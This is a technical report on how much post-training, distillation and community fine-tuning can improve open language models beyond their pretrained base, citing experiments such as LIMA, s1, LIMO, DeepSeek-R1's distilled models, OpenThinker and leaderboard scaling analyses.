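The 2023 paper LIMA, which describes a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style of answer to give. Critics objected that "knowledge" and "capabilities" were too vague to test.

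Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn the idea into a quantity,

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }.

This is the length in bits of the shortest program P that scores at least δ on task T when it can use a model with weights θ. The program may contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small change to the weights. If a short program is enough, most of the information needed for the task must already be in the model. Nobody can calculate the minimum length, so the team searched for short programs that work. The length of the shortest one they found is an upper limit on the minimum.

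A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough to bring Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. None of the pretrained models in the study had scored above 30% without help. The shortest successful programs mostly held a prompt with a few examples, so part of this jump is probably the model learning what form of answer to give. But a prompt could not have supplied the arithmetic and reading skills. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 67.6% with pretrained weights, but no program the team found got it above 1.1% with random weights.

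Post-training greatly shortened the program needed to reach a good score. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K, while the post-trained one gained little from anything longer than 10,000 bits. Post-training also raised the best score the team could reach, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. This gain is more than a change of style, though the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

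Reinforcement learning can work with even smaller changes. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze every weight of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes), which control a small adjustment to the weights. The model then scored 91% on GSM8K. Its starting score was 76% in one set-up and 88.2% in another, so the size of the gain depends on which is used as the baseline. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 196 numbers gave 87% of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion weights.

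That model had already been instruction-tuned. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, an update of 196 numbers gave only 29% of the full improvement. A tiny update seems to achieve the most when earlier post-training has already made some of the needed changes.

Morris and colleagues point out that a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training, so its correctness rewards carried at most 0.7 megabytes of information, a tiny amount compared with a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens. Reinforcement learning therefore has to rely mostly on what the model already knows.

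This doesn't prove that the base model sets a ceiling, because a learner can improve a great deal from very little feedback. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017, learned from self-play without imitating human games. Shen and colleagues explain that the same approach isn't yet practical for language models because there are so many possible answers, and a model with random weights would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining makes the first successes possible, but that doesn't show how far a model can go after them.

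### Fine-tuning without pretraining

The most direct challenge to the superficial alignment hypothesis comes from Hassid and colleagues, whose small network learned competition mathematics from random weights. They repeated the test with models of up to 14 billion parameters, and also tested programming. They fine-tuned each model on about 100 billion tokens of worked solutions in either mathematics or programming. Some models had no pretraining, some had been pretrained on 10 billion tokens of general web text, and some started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, which had been pretrained on 18 trillion tokens. The table gives pass@1 for the largest models. LiveCodeBench is a set of competitive programming problems, and the last column is an average over four mathematics contests.

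| Pretraining before fine-tuning | LiveCodeBench v5 | Contest mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 29.0% |
| 10 billion tokens | 53.9% | 42.2% |
| 18 trillion tokens (Qwen2.5-14B) | 60.3% | 44.8% |

Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-14B scored below 9% on the programming problems, even under lenient grading. A model fine-tuned from random weights reached 51.0% with no pretraining to draw on, so fine-tuning on this scale must teach a great deal. In mathematics, pretraining on ten billion tokens of ordinary web text closed 84% of the gap between no pretraining and full pretraining, and the other 18 trillion or so tokens added only 2.6 points.

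However, pretraining still played a part. Hassid and colleagues' models were not pretrained themselves, but they learned from OpenMathReasoning and OpenCodeReasoning-II, two public collections whose long worked solutions came from existing pretrained reasoning models. A hundred billion tokens is also far more than the thousand examples used in LIMA, and is closer in size to a small pretraining run.

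The resulting skill was also narrow. Models trained on mathematics did badly at programming, and vice versa, even when they started from Qwen. Hassid and colleagues acknowledge that competition problems are a favourable case because they need little knowledge of the world, and add that reinforcement learning still depends on pretraining. The experiment refutes the claim that post-training can only bring out what pretraining put in, but it does not show that a model could become generally capable without pretraining.

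### What a fixed base fixes

A base model's weights determine its starting score, once the prompt is good enough to show what the model can do. This starting score is the easiest limit to move, and a few hundred bytes of prompt or a short round of fine-tuning can raise it by tens of points.

The rate of improvement under reinforcement learning is harder to change, and there is fairly good evidence that pretraining affects it. Shen and colleagues found this effect in chess and mathematics, and Zhang and colleagues showed that the rate can drop to almost zero when the base model never succeeds. If two developers spend the same amount on reinforcement learning, the one with the better-pretrained base should expect to end up with the more capable model. Cursor's test suggests that continued pretraining can improve the rate, but the developer then has to pay for some of the training that the original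 pretraining left out.

The evidence for an absolute ceiling is weak. Most of the reinforcement learning runs in the chess study ended while scores were still rising, and the team had enough data to estimate where scores would level off only for the 20-million-parameter model. That estimated ceiling was higher for checkpoints with lower pretraining loss. This supports Yang's view, but only for reinforcement learning alone and in one very small model. Hassid and colleagues' results count against any ceiling set by pretraining data when a developer can also add worked solutions from elsewhere, at least in mathematics and programming.

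The number of parameters stays fixed, however, and may impose its own ceiling. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best scores of post-trained models on public leaderboards rise with pretraining compute. But larger models usually get more of that compute, so such data can't easily separate the effect of size from that of longer training. No experiment in this report took a large public base model and kept adding good data until it stopped improving.

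## How far do distillation and small sets of examples go?

Hassid and colleagues could train a network with random weights to do competition mathematics because other models had already generated millions of worked solutions for it to imitate. Developers who start from an open base model often train it on other models' outputs too. The gain depends on what those other models can supply and on what the base model has already learned.

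### Three ways to learn from a teacher

The simplest form of distillation is supervised fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers. It needs only the teacher's text, which a developer can get from a paid service or a public dataset. It works much better for reasoning if the text includes the teacher's reasoning trace. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) note that distillation from reasoning traces became possible when Gemini, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 made long traces visible to users.

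A written answer has only one token at each position. Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.5, "therefore" 0.3 and "hence" 0.2. If the answer happens to contain "therefore", training on it makes the other two less likely, though both were fine. A developer who can see the probabilities can train the student to match them, by minimising

Σₜ Σᵥ P_T(v) log( P_T(v) / P_S(v) ),

where v runs over every token in the vocabulary, and P_T and P_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at position t. Given enough sampled answers, fine-tuning on text would lead to the same result, so the advantage is that the student learns more from each example. *Efficient LLM Distillation for Bangladesh Legal Context* (2026), which describes a small legal model for smartphones, blames the missing probabilities for an early plateau in training on written answers. Several provisions of a law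 may bear on one question, and a single written answer doesn't show how the teacher weighed them. This method usually requires the teacher's weights, since commercial services rarely reveal full probabilities. It is also simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens.

With either method, the student trains on text the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue from its own text, including mistakes the teacher would seldom make. On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the attempts and the teacher grade them token by token. Training minimises the average, over the student's attempts, of

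Σₜ log( P_S(yₜ) / P_T(yₜ) ).

where yₜ is the token at position t of an attempt. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.03, the term for that token is log 20, or about 3, which pushes the student away from it. Unlike a final-answer reward, this gives feedback on every token. But the teacher's grade measures only how closely the student follows the teacher, so a correct step that the teacher finds improbable gets a bad grade.

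On-policy distillation needs a teacher that can repeatedly score another model's text during training, so in practice the developer needs the teacher's weights. A teacher that only gives written comments on attempts can work through an ordinary text service, but it supplies far less information. Developers can therefore use all three methods with an open-weight teacher, but usually only the first with a closed one.

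### DeepSeek's distilled models

DeepSeek used the simplest method when it released R1. It fine-tuned six open models on about 800,000 examples, 600,000 of them reasoning problems and 200,000 on general subjects, according to *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It applied no reinforcement learning to the students. The table gives the pass@1 scores in *DeepSeek-R1*, with the teacher in the last row.

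| Starting checkpoint | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The smallest student scored three times as high on AIME as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which got 9.3%, but only about half GPT-4o's score on LiveCodeBench. More surprisingly, distillation took Llama-3.1-8B to 50.4% on AIME, whereas the SimpleRL-Zoo team's reinforcement learning had left the same base model at 0.2%. The distillation used hundreds of thousands of examples and the reinforcement learning only about 8,000 problems. Still, Llama could clearly learn to solve such problems once it had solutions to copy.

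DeepSeek also compared the copy of Qwen2.5-32B it had distilled from R1 with a copy it trained using reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science for more than 10,000 steps, or over 5 million attempts.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

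Better recipes for reinforcement learning soon appeared, but even DAPO, which started from the same base model, reached only 50% on AIME, more than 20 points below the distilled model. Reliability doesn't fully explain the gap. When scored on their most common answer in 64 attempts, the earlier reinforcement learning model got 60.0% and the distilled model 83.3%. This fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that distilled models, unlike those trained with reinforcement learning, stay ahead of their base models when each is given many attempts.

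The comparison leaves out the cost of making R1, which got its skill through reinforcement learning on a much larger base model. DeepSeek had first tried reinforcement learning on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, but they showed no meaningful improvement on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A later run of about 10,000 steps on Qwen2-Math-7B did work, reaching 22.3%. It therefore seems more effective to let a large model discover how to solve the problems and then train the small model on its solutions.

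Developers can also apply reinforcement learning to a distilled model. In tests by Guha and colleagues, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.9% on 12 benchmarks. Other groups had trained that model further with reinforcement learning to make AceReason and Skywork-OR1, which averaged 52.9% and 51.6%.

### What a thousand examples can do

A group at Berkeley made Sky-T1, one of the first cheap reasoning models, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 examples from Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. The group advertised a training cost of under $450. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) cut the number of examples to 1,000, with traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Its training run took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which would cost about $14 at $2 per processor-hour, the price DeepSeek assumes for a similar chip. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang et al., 2025) used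 817 examples. Guha and colleagues instead built a set of 1.2 million, which costs far more to train on.

| Model | Examples | Teacher | Starting checkpoint | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.3% |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 50.0% |
| LIMO | 817 | DeepSeek-R1, other models and people | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 57.1% |
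| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.0% |

Budget forcing raised s1-32B's score from 50% to 56.7%, or two more correct answers out of 30. When the model is about to end its reasoning trace, the software blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait", so the model continues and sometimes finds its mistake. The benefit levels off after about six repetitions.

The s1 and LIMO teams started from the same checkpoint, but it scored 26.7% in the s1 tests and 16.5% in the LIMO tests. LIMO's gain is 40.6 points over its own baseline but would be 30.4 points over the s1 baseline, almost the same as the gain for s1 with budget forcing.

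The choice of examples affects the result. Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,029 questions, removed those that either of two Qwen models could already solve, and then sampled a thousand from 50 subjects, favoring long traces. Training on the selected thousand gave 50.0% on AIME, compared with 36.7% for a thousand picked at random. Training on the full set gave 53.3% and took 394 processor-hours instead of 7. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the full set and the selected thousand runs from −13 to +20 points, so the result doesn't rule out a large benefit from more data.

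Ye and colleagues tested difficulty separately. They had R1 solve three sets of 500 problems and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set of solutions. The copy trained on past AIME problems scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, about 16 points more than the copy trained on easy problems. Some of this difference may come from training on the same kind of exam.

These small sets work only on a base that is already strong. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and architecture, on the same 817 examples, it scored 10.0% on AIME. They attribute the 47-point difference to the newer model's better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code, though the two models also had different post-training. The size of the base matters too. Bespoke Labs made 17,000 examples with R1 and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on them. The 32-billion-parameter model scored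 63.3% on AIME 2024, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 14.3%.

For the smaller model, more examples helped a great deal. The next table follows the OpenThinker series, which grew out of the Bespoke dataset.

| 7-billion-parameter model | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | about 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% |
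| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% |

The questions and the teacher changed too, so quantity doesn't account for all of the improvement. Guha and colleagues ran over 1,000 experiments to find out what else contributed. Taking questions from the best two sources worked better than mixing 16 sources, and asking the teacher for 16 answers to each question worked about as well as collecting more questions.

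Guha and colleagues report that OpenThinker3-7B beats DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size by 20.5 points on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's model scored 33.2% in their tests, but DeepSeek reported 49.1%, which would reduce the lead to 4.6 points. The 15.3-point lead on AIME 2025, a benchmark they did not use while choosing their recipe, is better evidence.

Yang, who also worked on s1, concludes that the ability to reason is already latent in pretrained weights and that a thousand examples are enough to bring it out. The comparison with Qwen1.5 supports this for a strong 32-billion-parameter model. The OpenThinker results suggest that a smaller model still has much more to learn.

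### What a $14 training run leaves out

The price of a training run covers only the last step, not the earlier work of training the teacher and the starting checkpoint and choosing the examples. Muennighoff and colleagues generated 59,000 traces and kept 1,000. Ye and colleagues filtered tens of millions of problems, first with a 7-billion-parameter model and then with R1 and other reasoning models. Guha and colleagues' experiments together trained on about 26 times as many examples as the final dataset contains, if each experiment used their standard 31,600.

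A later version of s1 used R1's traces instead of Gemini's, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*. Google has not published what Gemini cost to build, but *DeepSeek-R1* gives figures for R1. Its post-training took 147,000 processor-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. That includes 5,000 hours, or $10,000, for making the fine-tuning data. R1's post-training cost roughly 20,000 times as much as the $14 run, not counting the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base.

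The low price is still accurate for anyone who can download the base model and the data. It shows how cheaply a skill can spread once one developer has paid to create it, but not what creating a new skill would cost.

### Why copying worked better in 2025 than in 2023

In early 2023 many developers thought they could match ChatGPT by fine-tuning a small open model on ChatGPT's answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

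The imitation models picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy layout, but they did no better than the base model on tests of knowledge and programming, and some scores fell as the team added data. Even so, when about 70 paid raters compared answers to 255 prompts without knowing which model had written them, they judged some 70% of the imitation model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. Asked about two reinforcement learning algorithms, one imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but nearly everything it wrote was wrong.

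Copying one narrow skill worked much better. After training on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers about facts in Wikipedia, the model improved greatly on such questions and nearly matched ChatGPT on them. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous set of examples or a better base model, and that open developers should focus on improving base models.

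Reasoning traces made distillation more effective because they show how to get from a question to an answer. Checking a result or dropping a failed approach helps with almost any problem, whereas a fact about one Wikipedia page is little help with the next. In Ye and colleagues' comparisons, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 100,000 conventional worked solutions lowered its AIME score from 16.5% to 6.5%, while fine-tuning it on 114,000 examples with R1's long traces raised the score to 50.2%. Gandhi and colleagues' experiment with Countdown also suggests this, since Llama benefited from examples of useful habits even when the answers were wrong.

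Qwen2.5 was also a far better base than LLaMA, and Gudibande and colleagues had said a better base would be necessary. The datasets had grown too. Hassid and colleagues' had 100 billion tokens, more than 600 times what the 2023 study used. Most of the new models were trained and tested on mathematics, code and science, which by the standards of 2023 is closer to copying a narrow skill than a whole model.

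The skill carries over to some other subjects. LIMO's examples were all mathematical, yet its score on GPQA Diamond rose from 48.0% to 66.7%. A model that already knows some physics and chemistry can use the same habits there. Traces seem to have removed the 2023 limit on learning to reason, but not the limit on learning facts that the examples don't contain. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard specialist questions, OpenThinker3-7B scored 10.2%, below its starting checkpoint's 12.7%.

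### Can a student pass its teacher?

Most student models in these projects scored below their teachers. On AIME, DeepSeek's best distilled model scored about 7 points below R1, and s1-32B scored about 3 points below Gemini. Guha and colleagues report an exception in an appendix, where a student scored higher than its teacher on a legal task.

The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Guha and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics solutions from different teachers. Training on QwQ-32B's solutions gave an average of 71.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 64.8% for R1's. Yet R1 is the better model overall and beats QwQ-32B by 23 points on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. QwQ's text may be easier for the student to learn from because both models belong to the Qwen family.

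A developer can also raise the limit on what a student can learn from its teacher by discarding the teacher's wrong answers. If a teacher solves a problem on 30% of attempts, 16 attempts will include at least one correct solution 99.7% of the time, so the student can train only on correct solutions even though the teacher usually fails. R1 gets 79.8% on AIME 2024 with one attempt per problem and 90.0% with 64, so filtering could supply correct solutions for about nine-tenths of problems like these, but not for the remaining tenth.

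This requires a way to recognise a correct answer. Without an answer key, a developer can keep only the solutions that agree with the teacher's most common answer. For R1, that answer is right 86.7% of the time on the same exam.

Surprisingly, filtering the examples did not help the OpenThoughts students. Those trained on examples that GPT models had checked averaged 61.4% on mathematics benchmarks, while those trained on a random set of the same size averaged 64.8%. Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately kept wrong answers in s1, and their grader judged only 53.6% of the examples correct. The likely explanation is that these students were far weaker than their teachers and could still learn a lot from the steps of a solution, even if its answer was wrong. Strict filtering also tends to remove the hardest problems.

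Filtering matters much more when the student is as capable as the teacher. In self-distillation, a model trains on its own answers. Training on all of them would teach it nothing on average, because each answer already appears as often as the model predicts, so all the new information comes from the filter. R1's second round of fine-tuning, which added about 4 points on AIME, used correct answers from the previous version, along with other data. Tang and colleagues used the same idea between Ring-Zero's two rounds of reinforcement learning.

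Self-distillation is a simple form of reinforcement learning that rewards successes and ignores failures, so it too needs a model that sometimes succeeds. Once no stronger teacher exists, developers must find new solutions through reinforcement learning, longer searches or human work. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going further may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

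### Who is learning from whom?

Many open models are now trained on other models' outputs, including some, like K2-Horizon, whose developers pretrained their own base. The American company Thinking Machines Lab released its first general model, Inkling, in July 2026. Relaying Financial Times reporting in *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*, 董静 (Dong Jing) writes that the company trained Inkling from scratch with an architecture based on DeepSeek-V3's, then improved it in post-training with data generated by Kimi K2.5. On the company's own benchmarks, Inkling scores below the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and below some Chinese models.

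American officials are more worried about Chinese companies copying American models than the reverse. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web (September 2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The six include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which makes Kimi. If the accusation is right, Inkling may have learned from American models indirectly.

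In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026), an unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks that July.

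The published experiments narrow down how much distillation explains, but they can't settle it. DeepSeek's comparison on Qwen2.5-32B shows that a strong teacher can add 25 points on a hard exam, so large-scale access to better models would be a real advantage. Yet R1-Zero and Ring-Zero reached high scores in mathematics through reinforcement learning without a teacher's worked examples, although R1-Zero is less clear evidence because its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had seen some OpenAI answers on the web. Distillation also works best on a strong base model, and the Chinese companies pretrained theirs themselves.

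## Which abilities improve in community fine-tunes, and which do not?

Companies, students and hobbyists also post-train open models, and many publish the results on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Some teach a base model to chat and follow instructions, while others train a model for one field or skill. Fino1-8B, for example, is a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on financial problems, and *mem-agent* (2025) describes a version of Qwen3-4B-Thinking trained with reinforcement learning to use a folder of notes as its memory. Some people instead merge two or more related models, averaging their weights without any training in the hope of combining their strengths.

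Hundreds of these variants may share one base model, so they form a natural experiment in which only the steps after pretraining differ. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran until March 2025, tested more than 600 variants of Llama-3-8B alone. However, nobody assigned the training methods at random, and people choose which results to publish.

### The best scores at each level of pretraining compute

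*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* uses existing scores for about 5,000 models and its team's own tests of another 2,400 released between April 2024 and March 2026. For each benchmark, the team estimated the scores that the best post-trained models reach at each level of pretraining compute.

They measured "best" by the 98th percentile, the score that only 2% of models at that level beat. The highest score would be a poor guide because it may come from a model trained on the test. One variant of Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on hard mathematics problems, while the next-best variant of the same base scored 8%.

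The team fitted the percentile with an S-shaped curve,

q(C) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + b·log₁₀ C)),

where C is the compute spent on pretraining the base model, y₀ is the lowest level of the curve, y₀ + L is the level at which it flattens out, and a and b set its position and steepness. The fitting procedure penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, which pushes the curve up until only about 2% of models remain above. The curve is thus a ceiling in a loose sense, since a few models always exceed it.

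The table gives the ceilings at 10²⁴ operations. That is slightly more than Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen2.5-7B, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Ceiling | Change over time | Gain from post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following precise instructions | 82.8% | some rise | large |
| MATH Level 5 | the hardest problems in the MATH collection | 53.9% | steady rise | large |
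| BBH | varied reasoning puzzles | 70.0% | stable | small |
| MMLU-Pro | exam questions in many subjects | 56.3% | stable | small |
| MuSR | reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | stable | small |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42.4% | stable | small |

The team tested whether a ceiling lasts by fitting it to models from one period and measuring what share of models from the next period beat it. On four benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of the expected 2%. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, more of the newer models beat the old ceiling than expected.

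The last column compares base models with the best variants built on them. On MMLU-Pro, the base models already scored nearly as high as those variants. A developer who wants a much higher score on the benchmark needs a better-pretrained base more than a better post-training recipe.

Some of the large gains on the other two benchmarks come from removing obstacles. Base models aren't trained to follow instructions, so they start low on IFEval. A model can also have a fault that keeps it from using abilities it already has. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a problem in the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B that made it reason in loops. Changing 0.016% of the weights raised the model's MATH-500 score from 7.9% to 48.1% and tripled its IFEval score. Critics objected to how the researchers presented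 GPT-6 Astra's skill, but an edit this small can hardly have taught the Qwen model much mathematics.

In a second analysis, *Prescriptive Scaling* modelled scores by parameter count and release date. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% to 94% over the period covered by the data, while the ceiling on MMLU-Pro rose from 15% to only 52%. Small models have nearly reached the top in mathematics, but larger ones still have a clear lead on broad knowledge. Because these estimates pool old and new base models, better pretraining may account for much of both rises.

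### New fine-tunes of old base models

Comparing recent fine-tunes of older base models with earlier fine-tunes better isolates the effect of post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling* divides models released after the leaderboard closed into those built on base families already on the leaderboard and those built on new families.

On most benchmarks, the best of the newly tested models stayed within the old ceilings. Another year of post-training work after DeepSeek published R1 did not visibly raise the scores that old base models could reach on knowledge or general reasoning. In mathematics, the ceiling rose mainly among models with the most pretraining compute, with little sign of a systematic rise among those with less. The team plots the old model families separately but does not quantify their improvement.

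This can be consistent with the jump to 94% for 13-billion-parameter models, because a small model can have a lot of pretraining compute. Training a model on 18 trillion tokens takes nine times as much compute as training one of the same size on 2 trillion.

The 98th percentile can also miss progress. Guha and colleagues built OpenThinker3-7B by fine-tuning an old Qwen2.5 model on 1.2 million examples. It scored 40 points higher on AIME 2024 than OpenThinker-7B, an earlier fine-tune of the same checkpoint. If only one group in a hundred has the resources for such a recipe, the percentile hardly changes. The ceilings therefore describe what strong community efforts usually reach, and a determined developer might get further.

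Other features of the data push scores up. People tend to publish variants that did well, and some train with the leaderboard in mind. The team also picked many of the newly tested models by number of likes on Hugging Face, so popular small models are heavily represented.

Test problems in the pretraining data could explain part of the rise in mathematics. The team looked for this indirectly in a separate set of frontier models. All of them came out after MATH-500, so any of them could have seen its problems, but only those released after February 6, 2025 could have seen the AIME 2025 exam. The team fitted

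logit(A) = α + β·logit(M) + γ·D,

where A and M are a model's scores on AIME 2025 and MATH-500, logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), and D is 1 for models released after the exam and 0 for the rest. If the later models had trained on the exam, they should do better on it than their MATH-500 scores predict, making γ positive. Among 90 models, γ was positive, but a shift that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

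There is no clear sign of contamination on AIME 2025, though a modest amount could have gone unnoticed. This doesn't rule out contamination in the community models' scores on MATH Level 5, whose problems come from the same old collection as MATH-500. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from memory.

### Does training in one field help in others?

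Leaderboard scores don't show whether training a model on one subject improves its skills in others. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing 18 models with their starting checkpoints on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, and knowledge-heavy fields such as law, medicine and finance. To find the models, the researchers searched Hugging Face in April 2025 for those with at least ten likes whose descriptions mentioned reasoning or chain of thought. Of the 466 they found, they confirmed that 31 had been through reinforcement learning. They chose 12 with public training data and added six others, mostly larger versions of the same models.

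On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the fields they were trained in and lost 3.2 points elsewhere, but 8 of the 18 got worse even in their own field. Without three programming models from a project called Absolute Zero, two of which improved by 25 and 30 points, the average gain in the trained field is 0.2 points. The Absolute Zero models started from Qwen2.5-Coder base models, and Hu and colleagues tested every model with its default chat prompt, so some of the improvement may come from learning to answer in that format.

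In the more informative, controlled part of the study, Hu and colleagues used GRPO to train three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, one on 40,000 mathematics problems, one on 40,000 programming problems and one on 40,000 questions from other subjects. Overall, no copy improved significantly outside its own field. The mathematics copy improved at programming but got worse on the knowledge-heavy tests. Repeating the mathematics run with another algorithm and another starting checkpoint gave similar gaps.

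| Starting checkpoint | Algorithm | Change in mathematics | Change in other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GRPO | +3.1 points | −1.8 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DAPO | +4.0 points | −1.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | GRPO | +6.5 points | +1.4 points |

Llama's small gain in other fields was statistically significant, so training a model on mathematics does not always weaken it elsewhere. The gap between fields grew during training and then levelled off.

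Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of reasoning each subject requires. Mathematics and programming follow strict logical steps, whereas a legal or medical question may require outside knowledge and weighing conflicting evidence. Oddly, the copy trained on other subjects got worse on the knowledge-heavy tests and better at mathematics. The researchers suggest that looser reasoning includes the stricter kind. Law, medicine and finance also each depend on their own facts, which practice on other questions doesn't supply, and this may matter just as much.

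Some of the knowledge scores look unreliable. Fino1-8B fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions whose answers are yes, no or maybe. Guessing would get about a third of them right, so a score of 3% suggests that the grading software could not find the model's answers, and the drop is weak evidence that it lost medical knowledge. Its fall from 64% to 48% on TabFact, which tests whether a model can tell if a table supports a statement, is more believable.

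### What post-training makes models forget

A model's average score can stay the same while it loses some correct answers and gains others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2026) therefore tracked individual questions. It used about 100 sets of questions to compare nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair consisting of a model before and after post-training. It counted an answer that changed from right to wrong as forgotten, and one that changed from wrong to right as a gain.

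Guessing produces some of these changes. For questions with k options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share that chance alone would turn from right to wrong as

F_chance = (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1),

where a and b are the accuracies before and after training, and subtract it from the observed share. Suppose a model's accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, because 15% of the answers turned wrong and 5% turned right. The formula gives 0.2 × 0.3 / 3, or 2%, so the adjusted rate of forgetting is 13%. The 10-point fall in the average understates it.

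Harmon and colleagues found that most instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, where moderate means a rate of 10–20%. Forgetting was highest on questions about culture and general knowledge, while mathematics improved. Training base models to reason, as DeepSeek did with its distilled models, brought larger gains in mathematics and logic. This training caused low forgetting in most categories, but moderate forgetting in knowledge and high forgetting in culture. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had similar effects on forgetting, and larger models generally forgot less.

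The s1 and LIMO models, each trained on a small dataset of about a thousand examples, forgot very little and gained little outside mathematics. With large datasets, the results depended on what the data covered. The OpenThinker models, trained on a broad mix, generally showed little to moderate forgetting and moderate gains. The OpenCodeReasoner models, trained only on programming, forgot much more and gained less.

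"Forgotten" here means only that the model no longer gave the right answer. Harmon and colleagues read the outputs and found that some programming models answered ordinary questions with code or didn't choose an option by its letter. Such a model may still contain the fact, and a different prompt might recover it. Thomson Reuters says it almost eliminated forgetting in its domain models, so the loss isn't inevitable.

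Community developers often turn to merging as a cheap remedy, by mixing the original weights back into the trained ones:

θ_merged = α·θ_before + (1 − α)·θ_after.

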